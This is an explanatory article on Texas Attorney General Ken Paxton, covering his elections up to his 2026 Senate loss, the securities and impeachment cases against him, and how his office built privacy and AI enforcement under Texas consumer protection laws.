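# Ken Paxton: from Texas legislator to attorney general and enforcer against AI companies

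## Legal training, years in the legislature and election campaigns

Ken Paxton, 63, is a Republican lawyer who has been attorney general of Texas since January 5, 2015. As of December 2026, he is in his last month in the job, and Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator, takes over on January 1, 2027. Paxton passed up a fourth term to run for the United States Senate. He beat the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, in a party runoff in May 2026 but lost the general election on November 3 to James Talarico, a Democratic state representative. Paxton became known for suing Democratic presidents and supporting Donald Trump. His office has also brought a series of cases against technology companies, most recently the AI developer OpenAI.

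The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Texans elect one every four years, separately from the governor, with no term limit. The work is mainly civil. Under the state constitution, the attorney general represents Texas in civil litigation and approves public bond issues but has no general power to prosecute crimes. In most criminal matters the office acts only when a local prosecutor asks for help, though the legislature has made some exceptions. The office also defends state agencies and state laws in court, collects child support, and sues businesses that cheat consumers. According to an official biography from the Texas Attorney General, the office has more than 4,000 employees, including nearly 750 lawyers who handle over 30,000 cases a year.

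The post is powerful because the attorney general has the freedom to choose. In consumer cases he decides which companies to investigate and sue, and no agency has to request the suit first. The office can also choose not to fight a case. When the Texas Republican Party sued the state to keep non-members out of its primaries, Paxton declined to defend the existing law, and critics pointed out that a closed primary would have helped his own Senate campaign. He can also delay giving a legal opinion. In February 2026 the county attorney of Hood County, where developers want to build data centers, asked him whether a county may declare a moratorium on industrial development. State law allows 180 days for such an opinion unless the office gives notice of a delay, and in late August the question was still unanswered.

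### Law practice and the legislature

Paxton was student body president at Baylor University, where he earned a bachelor's degree in psychology in 1985 and an MBA in 1986. He earned his law degree at the University of Virginia in 1991, joined the firm of Strasburger & Price, and later worked as in-house counsel for the department store company J.C. Penney. He then ran his own practice in McKinney, north of Dallas, for 14 years, according to his office. He handled estate planning, probate and real estate.

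Paxton entered politics in 2002, when redistricting left an open seat in the Texas House. He got 39 percent of the vote in the Republican primary, short of the majority that Texas requires, and then won the runoff with 64 percent. He easily won the general election, with 28,012 votes to the Democrat's 7,074, and the ones that followed. By 2010 he had no opponent. He represented District 70, in one of the fastest-growing parts of the state, for ten years.

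Paxton's record as a lawmaker is thin on detail, and its best-known summary is favorable. His National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) biography credits him with co-sponsoring and defending the Texas voter ID bill, protecting state sovereignty under the Tenth Amendment, and speaking up for religious liberty and against abortion. Apart from the voter ID bill, these are positions rather than specific legislation. The rest of the biography praises his "enormous political courage", so it is better evidence of what Paxton wanted credit for than of what he got passed.

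Paxton stood out in the House for challenging its speaker, Joe Straus, a fellow Republican. He ran against Straus after the 2010 elections, promising "bold action in defense of our conservative values". The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *A look at Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's tumultuous tenure* (2026) records that he challenged Straus in 2011 "but lost". In a fuller account, he withdrew before the House voted because he was certain to be beaten. The two are compatible, since withdrawing also meant losing the race, and the fuller account is probably accurate. Straus stayed on as speaker for years, but the challenge showed the party's right wing that Paxton would take on its own leadership.

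In 2012 he won the state Senate seat of the retiring Florence Shapiro, with no opponent in the primary. The Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so in his two years as a senator he served in only one regular session, from January to May 2013, and three short special sessions that summer. By the next regular session he was attorney general.

### Three elections for attorney general

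Greg Abbott, attorney general since 2002, decided to run for governor, leaving the office open. In the March 2014 Republican primary, Paxton faced Dan Branch, a state representative from Dallas, and Barry Smitherman, a member of the commission that regulates oil and gas. Paxton led with 44.5 percent, according to the Texas Secretary of State figures in Ballotpedia's *Ken Paxton*, and beat Branch in the runoff by 65 percent to 35. In November he defeated the Democrat, a Houston lawyer named Sam Houston, by almost 21 points.

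A grand jury indicted him for securities fraud in July 2015, seven months into the term. Still, no Republican ran against him in the 2018 primary, and President Trump endorsed him. In the general election, Paxton beat Justin Nelson, a Democratic lawyer, by 50.6 percent to 47.0. He received about 1.45 million more votes than in 2014, but the Democratic total more than doubled. Part of the Democratic gain came from a strong year for the party, as Beto O'Rourke, a Democrat on the same ballot, came within 2.6 points of Senator Ted Cruz.

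By 2022 Paxton's own senior staff had also accused him of bribery, and this time he drew serious Republican opponents: George P. Bush, the state's land commissioner and a grandson of the first President Bush; Eva Guzman, a former justice of the Texas Supreme Court; and Congressman Louie Gohmert. More than 57 percent of primary voters chose someone other than Paxton, but he beat Bush in the runoff, 68 percent to 32. Low turnout helped him considerably. The runoff drew fewer than half as many voters as the primary, and Paxton won it with 190,000 fewer votes than he had received in March, because most people who had backed Guzman and Gohmert either stayed home or voted for him. In November he beat Rochelle Garza, an immigration lawyer, by nearly ten points and began a third term. The Texas House impeached him the following May, and the Senate acquitted him in September 2023.

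### Suits against the federal government

Much of Paxton's support among Republican voters comes from what he did as attorney general between those elections. Abbott had regularly sued the Obama administration, and Paxton continued to do so. NAAG counts eight federal suits in his first year, on the environment, health care, religious freedom and immigration. The most important was a 26-state case against President Obama's plan to shield several million unauthorized immigrants from deportation. Abbott had filed it in December 2014, weeks before Paxton took over, and Paxton continued the case until the courts blocked the plan.

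Paxton's office has given different totals for his lawsuits against the Obama administration. An early official biography, the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton*, counts 22 suits over two years, five of which reached the U.S. Supreme Court. The later version counts 27, six of which reached the Court. Either total averages about one suit a month. The pace doubled under President Biden, to 106 legal actions in four years.

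Paxton's success rate against the federal government depends on who calculates it and when. According to his later Texas Attorney General biography, he obtained "an injunction or other winning ruling" in more than 75 percent of these cases. This measure is generous because it counts an early ruling as a win even if a higher court later overturns it. The same page lists among his successes a district court decision that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court threw out that suit in 2021, ruling that Texas and its allies lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles a party to sue. For the Biden years, his success rate was about two-thirds. That is still high for a state suing the federal government, and it means the suits did more than bring him good publicity.

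The lawsuit that helped Paxton most with Trump was filed in December 2020. It asked the Supreme Court to set aside the presidential results in four states that Biden had won. Trump called it "the big one", but the Court quickly refused to hear it, again for lack of standing. Legal experts also doubted its merits, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Paxton spoke about the case at Trump's rally in Washington on January 6, 2021, before the attack on the Capitol. Five years later, Trump cited Paxton's support as a reason for endorsing him over Cornyn.

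### The 2026 Senate race

Cornyn was in some ways the obvious target. He had been attorney general himself before entering the Senate in 2002, and he belonged to the party's business-minded wing, which Paxton had been fighting since the speaker's race. He had helped pass a bipartisan gun safety law in 2022, after the school massacre in Uvalde, and had once questioned whether Trump could last politically. On his campaign website, which Ballotpedia reproduces, Paxton promised to "take a sledgehammer to the DC establishment" and cited more than 100 suits against the Biden administration as proof that he would.

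Cornyn's side responded by pointing to Paxton's legal troubles and arguing that he might lose the seat. Polls gave that argument some support, since Paxton tended to do worse than Cornyn against Democrats. Few people thought the risk was great, and in December 2025 three of the main election forecasters rated the general election "Likely Republican".

Neither Paxton nor Cornyn won a majority in the March 3 primary, in which Congressman Wesley Hunt also ran. On May 14, during the runoff campaign, Paxton blocked property tax increases in 132 cities that his office said had not complied with a new state law. Trump, who had earlier said he supported all three candidates, endorsed Paxton on May 19. Paxton won the May 26 runoff with 64 percent of the vote. Bloomberg Government's *Paxton Trounces Cornyn in Texas After Trump's Endorsement* (2026) described the primary as one of the most expensive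 in Senate history. Cornyn was the first sitting senator from Texas to lose renomination since 1970. *Ken Paxton defeats John Cornyn in Texas U.S. Senate GOP runoff* (Birenbaum, Guo and Martinez, 2026) called the result "a crushing blow" to the state party's old guard.

Paxton also won in a small electorate. KSAT's *Ken Paxton wins US Senate Republican nomination over incumbent John Cornyn* (2026) puts his total at 885,949 votes with every precinct reporting, in a state with about 19 million registered voters. He had now won four runoffs, each with 64 to 68 percent of the vote. Runoffs suited him because the Republicans who vote in them are the most committed.

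Talarico, 37, is a former teacher and a seminary student who talked about his faith on the campaign trail. He raised more than $146 million, while Paxton relied mainly on outside groups backed by Elon Musk. Polls had Talarico narrowly ahead, and he won easily. Reported margins differ because some date from election night. Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, gave him 60 percent that evening, with votes still coming in. The full statewide count has Talarico at 55.1 percent and Paxton at 43.0. State officials have until December 7 to certify the result, and they have no discretion over certification, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas elections aren't official until they get certified. Here's how it works* (2026). Paxton did not contest the result. He congratulated Talarico in a brief concession speech and, as Birenbaum (2026) reported,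 promised to pray for him.

| Statewide contest | Paxton | Nearest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 primary | 569,034 (44.5%) | Dan Branch, 428,034 (33.4%) |
| 2014 primary runoff | 489,586 (65%) | Dan Branch, 263,194 (35%) |
| 2014 general election | 2,742,646 (58.8%) | Sam Houston, 1,773,108 (38%) |
| 2018 general election | 4,193,207 (50.6%) | Justin Nelson, 3,898,098 (47.0%) |
| 2022 primary | 823,199 (42.7%) | George P. Bush, 439,240 (22.8%) |
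| 2022 primary runoff | 633,223 (68.0%) | George P. Bush, 298,577 (32.0%) |
| 2022 general election | 4,278,986 (53.4%) | Rochelle Garza, 3,497,267 (43.7%) |
| 2026 Senate primary runoff | 885,949 (64%) | John Cornyn, 501,725 (36%) |
| 2026 Senate general election | 4,250,704 (43.0%) | James Talarico, 5,447,080 (55.1%) |

Paxton received about 4.2 million votes in each of his last three general elections. That was enough to win in 2018 and 2022, when his Democratic opponents each received fewer than four million. In 2026, nearly 1.9 million more people voted than in 2022, but his total did not rise.

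It is harder to say how much of the defeat was Paxton's own doing. Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, noted that no Democrat had won a Senate election in Texas since 1988, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton's Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico*, blamed Paxton for running "as a grudge match". But Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot, so any Republican would have struggled. In the race to succeed Paxton as attorney general, the Republican nominee, Mayes Middleton, lost to Johnson by six and a half points and drew about 253,000 more votes than Paxton did. This rough comparison suggests that the party's bad year accounts for about half of Paxton's deficit, and the two Senate candidates for the rest.

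## Securities charges, whistleblowers and the 2023 impeachment

Paxton was under felony indictment for nearly ten of his twelve years as attorney general, and the FBI began investigating him in 2020. He denied wrongdoing throughout, and no court convicted him. Only the accusations in the impeachment went to trial.

### The securities case

The criminal charges concerned Servergy, a technology startup in McKinney, and some of the alleged conduct took place while Paxton was a legislator. Prosecutors said he had persuaded investors to buy at least $100,000 of its stock without telling them that the company would pay him for it. One investor was Byron Cook, then a fellow Republican lawmaker, according to Axios' *Ken Paxton avoids trial and potential felony conviction* (2024). In July 2015 a grand jury in Collin County, Paxton's home county, indicted him on two counts of securities fraud and one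 of failing to register with the State Securities Board, and he pleaded not guilty.

The securities case took almost nine years to get close to trial. ABA Journal's *Texas AG Ken Paxton makes deal to avoid felony securities trial* attributes the delay to disputes over whether to hold the trial in the Dallas area or Houston and over the special prosecutors' fees. Jeff Blackard, a donor to Paxton's campaign, filed a lawsuit that disrupted the prosecutors' pay, and the House later treated the resulting delay as misconduct by Paxton. The delay helped Paxton, who won two more elections before any jury could hear the evidence.

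On March 26, 2024, three weeks before the trial date, the prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if Paxton did 100 hours of community service, took 15 hours of legal ethics classes and paid $271,000 in restitution to the investors. This arrangement, called pretrial diversion, allows a defendant to avoid trial without pleading guilty. Paxton had 18 months to meet the conditions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ken Paxton fraud charges dismissed after paying restitution, completing community service*, and would have faced a new trial date if he had failed.

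The charges were dismissed on June 18, 2025. Bloomberg Law reported the dismissal that day in *Paxton Felony Case Dropped After Restitution Paid, Hours Worked* (2025). By then Paxton had paid the restitution, finished the community service and taken 30 hours of ethics training, twice what the agreement required. Some accounts treat the agreement itself as the end of the case. The news organization ProPublica, for example, wrote in April 2025 that prosecutors had dropped the charges the year before, though they had only promised to.

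Paxton admitted no wrongdoing. His lawyer, Dan Cogdell, said in 2024 that the deal was "not a plea bargain" and that Paxton was not guilty, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Ken Paxton's felony case dismissed after completing pretrial diversion program*. Brian Wice, one of the prosecutors, called the dismissal fair to both sides. The charges never went to trial, although Paxton paid the people who said he had misled them.

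Paxton did have to answer questions under oath in a separate investing dispute involving his wealth manager, Charles Loper III. His depositions, from 2019 and 2022, are both sealed. Talarico's Senate campaign asked a Collin County court in August 2026 to release them (Guo, 2026, *Paxton ally opposes Talarico's bid to unseal AG's depositions*). Loper's lawyer, Mitch Little, replied that the campaign had no standing to ask. Little is a Republican state representative who also defended Paxton at his impeachment trial. The request was still pending in early October.

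### The whistleblowers and Nate Paul

The accusations from inside Paxton's office were more serious because they concerned how he used its powers. In September 2020 eight of his most senior aides reported him to the FBI. They accused him of bribery and of abusing his office to help Nate Paul, an Austin real estate investor and friend who had donated $25,000 to him in 2018. Federal agents had raided Paul's home and business in 2019, and Paul complained that they had mistreated him. Paul was also trying to stop lenders from foreclosing on his properties.

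According to the aides, Paxton spent much of the spring and summer of 2020 on Paul's problems. He had his staff intervene in a lawsuit between Paul and a charity, the Mitte Foundation, and pressed them for a hurried legal opinion that helped Paul delay foreclosure sales. He also sought confidential records about the investigation of Paul and hired an outside lawyer, Brandon Cammack, to look into Paul's complaints. Cammack issued more than 30 grand jury subpoenas, some of them to banks that had lent to Paul's businesses.

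The aides learned of the bank subpoenas only after Cammack had sent them. They also learned that Paul had hired a woman Paxton was having an affair with. The group then went to the FBI. Jeff Mateer, then Paxton's top deputy, later testified that "everything regarding Mr. Paul was coming to a head".

These eight people were hard to dismiss as political enemies. Paxton had hired all of them, and they included a lawyer whom Trump had nominated to be a federal judge, a longtime federal prosecutor and David Maxwell, a former Texas Ranger who ran the office's law enforcement division. Some resigned after making their report, and Paxton fired four: Maxwell, Blake Brickman, Mark Penley and Ryan Vassar. In November 2020 those four sued under the Texas Whistleblower Act, which protects public employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities.

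Paxton's office published a long report in his defense. In court, his lawyers argued that the Texas Whistleblower Act did not apply to him because he was an elected official, not a public employee. A state appeals court rejected that argument in October 2021, saying his reading of the law would strip protection from employees who report misconduct by any of the state's thousands of elected officials (The Texas Tribune, 2021).

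In February 2023 Paxton agreed to settle for $3.3 million. The money had to come from the legislature, so he asked the Texas House for it.

### The House votes to impeach

House members wanted Paxton to explain publicly why taxpayers should pay. In March the House's General Investigating Committee quietly began looking into the allegations behind the lawsuit. According to The Texas Tribune's *Live updates* (2023), the committee later wrote that the request for money had led to the investigation and so to the impeachment. Without it, the House might well have left the matter to the courts.

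Just before the committee presented its findings in late May, Paxton accused the House speaker, Dade Phelan, of presiding while drunk and told him to resign. Lawyers in Paxton's office argued that the House could not impeach him for anything he had allegedly done before voters re-elected him in 2022, an idea known as the forgiveness doctrine. The committee answered that the doctrine did not apply and cited the 1917 impeachment of Governor James Ferguson.

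The resolution, the Texas House of Representatives' *Articles of Impeachment*, contains 20 charges. They fall into five groups:

| Articles | What the House alleged | Paxton's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I–V | He used the office to help Paul, through the charity lawsuit, the foreclosure opinion, confidential records and Cammack's subpoenas | Paul's complaint deserved scrutiny, and he had told Cammack to "find the truth" | Acquitted |
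| VI–VIII, XV | He fired the whistleblowers, then hid the facts with a sham inquiry, a misleading report and the settlement | The aides were disloyal and should have come to him before the FBI | Acquitted |
| IX–X | He took bribes from Paul, who hired the woman and renovated Paxton's house | The charges were false, and the Paxtons had paid for the renovation | Acquitted |
| XI–XIV | He delayed the securities trial, made false statements to the State Securities Board and left financial interests off his disclosure forms | He had pleaded not guilty in the securities case | Dismissed without trial |
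| XVI–XX | Broader charges, mostly resting on the others, such as conspiracy and unfitness for office | Not guilty | Acquitted |

On May 27 the House adopted all 20 articles by 121 votes to 23, with two members present but not voting. Sixty Republicans and 61 Democrats voted in favor, and all the votes against came from Republicans. Paxton called the impeachment a "politically motivated sham". Charlie Geren, a Republican on the investigating committee, said that Paxton had phoned members on the House floor and threatened them with consequences at the next election.

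Texas law automatically suspends an impeached official until the Senate reaches a verdict. Paxton's first assistant, Brent Webster, ran the office for a few days. Governor Abbott then appointed John Scott as interim attorney general, and in July replaced him with Angela Colmenero, one of the governor's aides.

### The Senate trial

The trial began on September 5, 2023. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who leads the Senate, presided, and 12 House members, called managers, prosecuted the case with the help of outside lawyers. To convict Paxton on an article of impeachment, they had to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, and win the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Paxton's wife, Angela, was one of the 31 senators. The Senate barred her from voting but counted her as present, which raised the number of votes needed from 20 to 21. Even with all 12 Democrats,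 the managers needed nine of the 18 Republicans who could vote.

Paxton pleaded not guilty, attended only two days of the trial and did not testify. On the first day, the Senate voted 24 to 6 against dismissing all the charges.

The managers relied on Paxton's former staff. Maxwell said he had told Paxton that Paul was a criminal and that Paxton would "get himself indicted" if he kept helping Paul. Cammack testified that Paxton never mentioned being Paul's friend and that, after the whistleblowers exposed the arrangement, Paxton went back on a promise to pay him. Paxton's lead lawyer, Tony Buzbee, who later did legal work for the state, described the aides as disloyal employees who had jumped to conclusions. Vassar's testimony that the group "took no evidence" to the FBI helped Buzbee, though Vassar then clarified that he considered his own account to be evidence.

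The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton acquitted on all 16 articles of impeachment* (2023) describes mixed evidence on the renovation. Drew Wicker, a personal aide, said he heard Paxton ask a contractor for granite countertops and the contractor reply that he would have to "check with Nate". Buzbee then got Wicker to confirm from photographs that the kitchen had not changed. The defense also produced records of the Paxtons paying for work on the house. But the managers pointed out that a $121,617 payment was dated the day the aides went to the FBI, which suggested that Paxton had paid only once he knew he was in trouble. They also showed that Paul had dealt directly with the contractor about other repairs.

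The main witness on the second bribery charge, the woman Paul had hired, did not testify. She came to the Capitol, but her lawyers said she would invoke her right against self-incrimination, and Patrick declared her unavailable. Paul did not testify either.

On September 16, after about eight hours of private deliberation, the Senate acquitted Paxton on all 16 articles it voted on. No article received more than 14 of the 21 votes needed to convict. Only two Republicans voted to convict on any article, Kelly Hancock on 12 and Robert Nichols on 11. Paxton returned to office immediately.

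Before the trial, the Senate had set aside the other four articles, which concerned the securities case and Paxton's financial disclosures. After acquitting him, it dismissed them, 19 to 11, without ruling on whether the charges were true. Under the proposed trial rules, the Texas Senate's *Rules of Impeachment*, such a dismissal would close the matter but would not count as an acquittal.

### Two explanations of the verdict

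Most Republicans who voted to acquit, including Senator Charles Schwertner, said the managers had not met their burden of proof. Others objected to how the House had acted. Paul Bettencourt complained that its committee had not put witnesses under oath or let Paxton's lawyers question them. Patrick, who had kept his opinions to himself during the trial, attacked the House afterward for impeaching a statewide official after only three days of consideration.

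Democrats mostly attributed the acquittal to politics. The Texas Tribune's *Senate Republicans say House managers failed to meet high burden of proof* (2023) quotes Carol Alvarado as saying that outside groups had bombarded Republican senators with text messages and that "they caved to that pressure". Royce West said some Republicans had wanted to convict but changed their votes once it was clear that there would not be 21 votes for conviction. The state party's leader had promised to punish Republicans who voted to convict. A few months before the trial, a political action committee that was threatening Paxton's Republican opponents in the House gave Patrick's campaign $1 million and lent it another $2 million.

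Neither explanation accounts for all the votes. Six Republicans, including Bettencourt and Kolkhorst, voted to dismiss every article on the first day, before hearing any witnesses, so something other than the trial evidence must have first persuaded them. But only two Democrats voted to convict on every article, and one article got just two votes to convict. Parts of the case evidently seemed weak even to senators who had no political reason to protect Paxton. West's account of switched votes is plausible, and Alvarado also said people had changed their minds, but both are Democrats describing a closed meeting.

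Nathan Johnson, the Democratic senator who will succeed Paxton as attorney general, was more generous to Republicans than most of his party was, saying that many had discussed the evidence in good faith, though these discussions had not changed the outcome. Politics probably mattered most in the bribery and abuse-of-office charges. The testimony against Paxton on those charges was substantial, but the demanding standard of proof gave reluctant Republicans a respectable reason to acquit.

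### The whistleblower judgment and the federal investigation

After the acquittal, the whistleblowers' settlement was still unfunded, so they went back to court and tried to question Paxton under oath. In 2024 he announced that he would stop contesting the facts of the case, although his lawyers had fought very similar allegations at the impeachment trial. He said he wanted to end "wasteful litigation", while the whistleblowers said he wanted to avoid testifying. In November 2024 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Paxton and three of his deputies did not have to give depositions, because his concession had left no facts in dispute.

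On April 4, 2025, Judge Catherine Mauzy ruled that Paxton's office had violated the Whistleblower Act and awarded the four men $6.6 million, twice the amount of the rejected settlement. The Texas Tribune's *Attorney General Ken Paxton's former aides win $6.6 million in whistleblower case* (2025) puts the individual awards at between $1.1 million and $2.1 million, covering lost wages, emotional pain, legal fees and other costs. Paxton gave up his defense but never said the accusations were true, so Tom Nesbitt, a lawyer for two of the men, went too far in saying that Paxton had "admitted" breaking the law. Paxton called the result "a ridiculous judgment". The ruling establishes that his office broke the law by firing the aides, but not that he took bribes from Paul.

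Paxton appealed, then dropped the appeal in early July 2025, before his first brief was due. Klibanoff (2026) wrote in *Paxton whistleblower endorses Talarico in Texas Senate race* that he did not appeal, which is true only in that he never followed through. The whistleblowers' lawyers said the appeal had kept the legislature from funding the judgment in its 2025 session, and that interest would add $1.2 million if the state did not pay until 2027. The state, not Paxton personally, owes the money. It is unclear whether the legislature has paid.

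The federal investigation had also ended by then, without charges. In 2023 the Justice Department's public integrity section, which handles corruption cases from Washington, took it over from federal prosecutors in west Texas. Paxton's lawyers had pushed for the change, and the department never explained it. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, the department decided not to prosecute. The Associated Press revealed the decision in April 2025, in a report CBS News published as *Biden administration's DOJ decided not to charge Texas AG Ken Paxton*. Its anonymous sources said a senior career official had recommended against prosecution because of doubts about winning a conviction, and that political appointees had played no part in the decision.

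Investigators in Texas had believed there was enough evidence to indict Paxton, but Biden's Justice Department decided not to charge him. These judgments could both be correct, because an indictment requires much less proof than a conviction. Cogdell said he had never thought the government had a case, while the whistleblowers' lawyers accused the department of "political cowardice". Despite the department's decision, Paxton kept accusing it of colluding with the House to impeach him. Paul pleaded guilty in January 2025 to making a false statement to a lender, a charge that did not involve Paxton.

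### Texas v. Pennsylvania and the bar case

Paxton also faced professional discipline over *Texas v. Pennsylvania*, his December 2020 suit asking the U.S. Supreme Court to block Pennsylvania, Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin from using their election results to choose presidential electors. He argued that officials there had changed voting rules without their legislatures' approval. The Court found that Texas lacked standing because it had no legally recognized interest in how other states run their elections. The State Bar of Texas later sued Paxton for misconduct, alleging that he had made false claims in the election case. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the bar's suit in January 2025, ProPublica reported. Weeks earlier, in a parallel case against Webster, it had ruled that disciplining Webster over the election suit's contents would interfere with the attorney general's constitutional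 powers. The bar's case against Paxton ended without a ruling on whether he had misled the U.S. Supreme Court.

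## How the office built its privacy and technology enforcement

While Paxton was fighting these cases, his office became one of the country's most active state enforcers against technology companies. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least two dozen suits against large ones in five years. The legislature made most of this possible by writing the laws, the oldest of them in 1973, and funding staff. Paxton was willing to use those laws against very large companies, and he relied heavily on private law firms to do it.

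### Five laws

| Law | In force since | What it forbids or requires | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) | 1973 | Forbids false, misleading or deceptive business conduct | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Biometric identifier law (CUBI) | 2009 | Forbids capturing fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans or hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose without notice and consent | Up to $25,000 per violation |
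| Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA) | July 2024 | Lets people see, correct and delete the data a company holds on them and refuse its sale; requires consent for sensitive data | Up to $7,500 per violation |
| SCOPE Act (Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment) | September 2024 | Forbids social platforms from selling minors' data without a parent's consent; requires tools for parents | Up to $10,000 per violation, through the DTPA |
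| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) | January 2026 | Forbids building or running AI systems with certain harmful intentions | $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues |

The DTPA is the most useful of these because it applies to almost any product, including ones that did not exist in 1973, as long as the seller misled people about it. Under the Texas Legislature's *2025 Texas Statutes* (2025), the Consumer Protection Division, the part of the office that sues businesses, can seek an order to stop the conduct, compensation for consumers and a penalty. If the scheme aimed to take money from people aged 65 or over, the court can add up to $250,000. In 2019, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* cut the maximum penalty per violation from $20,000 to $10,000.

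Even the lower figure can become enormous.

Suppose an app company falsely tells its Texas customers that it deletes their photos. If 500 customers saw the statement and the court counts a separate violation for each customer, the maximum penalty is 500 × $10,000, or $5 million. With 50,000 customers it is $500 million, and with a million it is $10 billion. If the court treats the statement as one violation, the maximum is $10,000 no matter how many people saw it.

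These amounts are maximums, and the judge or jury sets the actual penalty after considering factors such as the seriousness of the violation, the company's history and the sum needed to deter future violations. A company with millions of users cannot easily predict the penalty, so it has a strong reason to settle.

CUBI has the highest maximum penalty of the four older laws, and only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. The office did not use it for more than a decade. Legislators have since narrowed it for AI developers through an amendment that took effect in January 2026. The biometric chapter of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* now exempts the use of biometric identifiers to train AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. The amendment also clarified that having a photo on the internet does not count as consent unless the person in it made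 it public.

A federal court in Texas has blocked parts of the SCOPE Act in two rulings, which George and Newman (2025) describe in *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy*. In August 2024 it blocked the requirement that platforms filter harmful content for minors, finding that this probably violated free speech, was too vague and conflicted with federal law. In February 2025 it also blocked the age checks and the limits on targeted advertising. Paxton's office appealed both rulings. The injunctions did not cover the data-sharing rules or the parental tools, over which the office had sued TikTok in October 2024.

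### Why the AI law is hard to use

TRAIGA is the only one of the five laws written for AI, and it requires the state to prove the most. A company violates it by building or running a system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime, so showing that the system had that effect is not enough. The discrimination rule also requires intent, which worse results for one group do not prove by themselves. Some provisions, including the ban on systems for making child sexual abuse images or illegal deepfakes, require "sole intent", so a developer with any other purpose has a defense.

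The first draft, in December 2024, was much broader and resembled the AI laws of Colorado and the European Union, which put duties on companies based on the risk a system poses. According to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, legislators narrowed it to intentional acts after President Trump issued an order in January 2025 against burdensome AI rules.

The procedure also favors companies. Under TRAIGA's chapter of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, the attorney general can open an investigation only after someone complains through the office's website. If he decides a company broke the law, he must notify it in writing and wait 60 days. He cannot sue if, by then, the company has fixed the problem, documented the fix and changed its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and $80,000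 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A company can also escape liability if another person misused its system, or if it found the violation through its own testing.

Even without a complaint, the office can enforce TRAIGA against violations it discovers while investigating under another state law, according to Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues in *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation*. The intent requirement and the 60-day cure period are harder to avoid. By May 2026 the office had brought no case under TRAIGA, according to Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026).

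The DTPA also has a political advantage, because an AI case based on ordinary deception is less likely to bring Paxton into conflict with Trump, a fellow Republican. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the White House's March 2026 framework would let states keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to children.

### The privacy and technology team

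On June 4, 2024, four weeks before the TDPSA took effect, Paxton announced a team inside the Consumer Protection Division to enforce privacy and technology laws. The team's focus already included AI, and the Texas Tribune quoted Paxton's warning about companies that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly".

The legislature had put up "millions of dollars" for the new privacy law, according to State AG Report's *Texas AG Gearing Up for “Aggressive” Enforcement*. An official estimate for the Texas Legislature forecast that the law would cost the state about $5.6 million in fiscal year 2024 and $2 million in 2025, with 12 new employees, though this was not the sum that legislators approved. According to another estimate for the legislature, the office had asked for five lawyers and seven other staff, including two data analysts and a programmer, who could help work out what a product does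 with people's data.

By March 2025 the team had more than ten lawyers. AdExchanger's *Texas Is Getting Tough On Data Protection* put the whole privacy staff at roughly 20, compared with just over 40 in California, which has a separate privacy agency, and four in Oregon. Few states had anything similar. According to Regulatory Oversight, most attorneys general were short of money for privacy work, gave it to existing divisions and often worked with other states. The office told the Texas Legislature that it would need another 12 employees for TRAIGA, at about $1.27 million a year.

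The office's privacy work predates its new team. Paul Singer, who spent two decades in the office and once led its Consumer Protection Division, described the recent cases as the "culmination" of 20 years of privacy enforcement. Texas had sued over junk faxes and, in 2007, became one of the first states to enforce the federal law on children's online privacy. In *How Texas strives to be US state privacy enforcement leader*, Duball found no particular motive for the expansion and suggested that it might simply come down to money and appetite.

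MLex's *Texas AG Paxton touts state's enforcement under privacy law after a year* (2025) noted that in July 2025 the office published an account of the first year. The office reported investigating more than 200 companies, receiving over 2,000 complaints through a new privacy portal, and sending dozens of notices of TDPSA violations. These figures measure activity rather than results. Twenty people cannot have looked deeply into 200 companies in a year, so many of the inquiries were probably short.

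### From complaint to settlement

The office can open a case in response to a consumer's complaint or on its own initiative, as it did in June 2024 when it began looking into how carmakers use drivers' data. It usually then issues a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over documents or answer questions before any lawsuit is filed. Under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.153*, part of the TDPSA, the office can demand a company's own assessment of the risks in its data practices if it has reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. In a TRAIGA investigation, the office can ask what kind of data a developer used for training, how the developer measures performance and what limitations it knows about.

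Most inquiries appear to end at this stage, since the office has filed far fewer lawsuits than the 200 investigations it has opened. Tyler Bridegan, then the office's director of privacy and technology enforcement, advised companies in April 2025 to "engage early and engage often". He said the office would accept a practice that complied with California's rules and was not interested in quibbling over the wording of privacy notices.

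If talks fail, the office normally has to contact a company only seven days before suing under the DTPA, and the company cannot block the suit by stopping the conduct. Under TRAIGA, the company has 60 days to avoid a suit by stopping the conduct. The parties can also end an investigation without a contested suit through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise about future conduct in which the company usually does not admit wrongdoing. The office later used these powers on AI companies, including Pieces Technologies, Character.AI and OpenAI.

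The DTPA lets Paxton's office sue in any county where the company has done business, which for a national company could be almost anywhere in Texas. The office sued Meta in Harrison County, on the Louisiana border, and brought its Google cases in Victoria and Midland.

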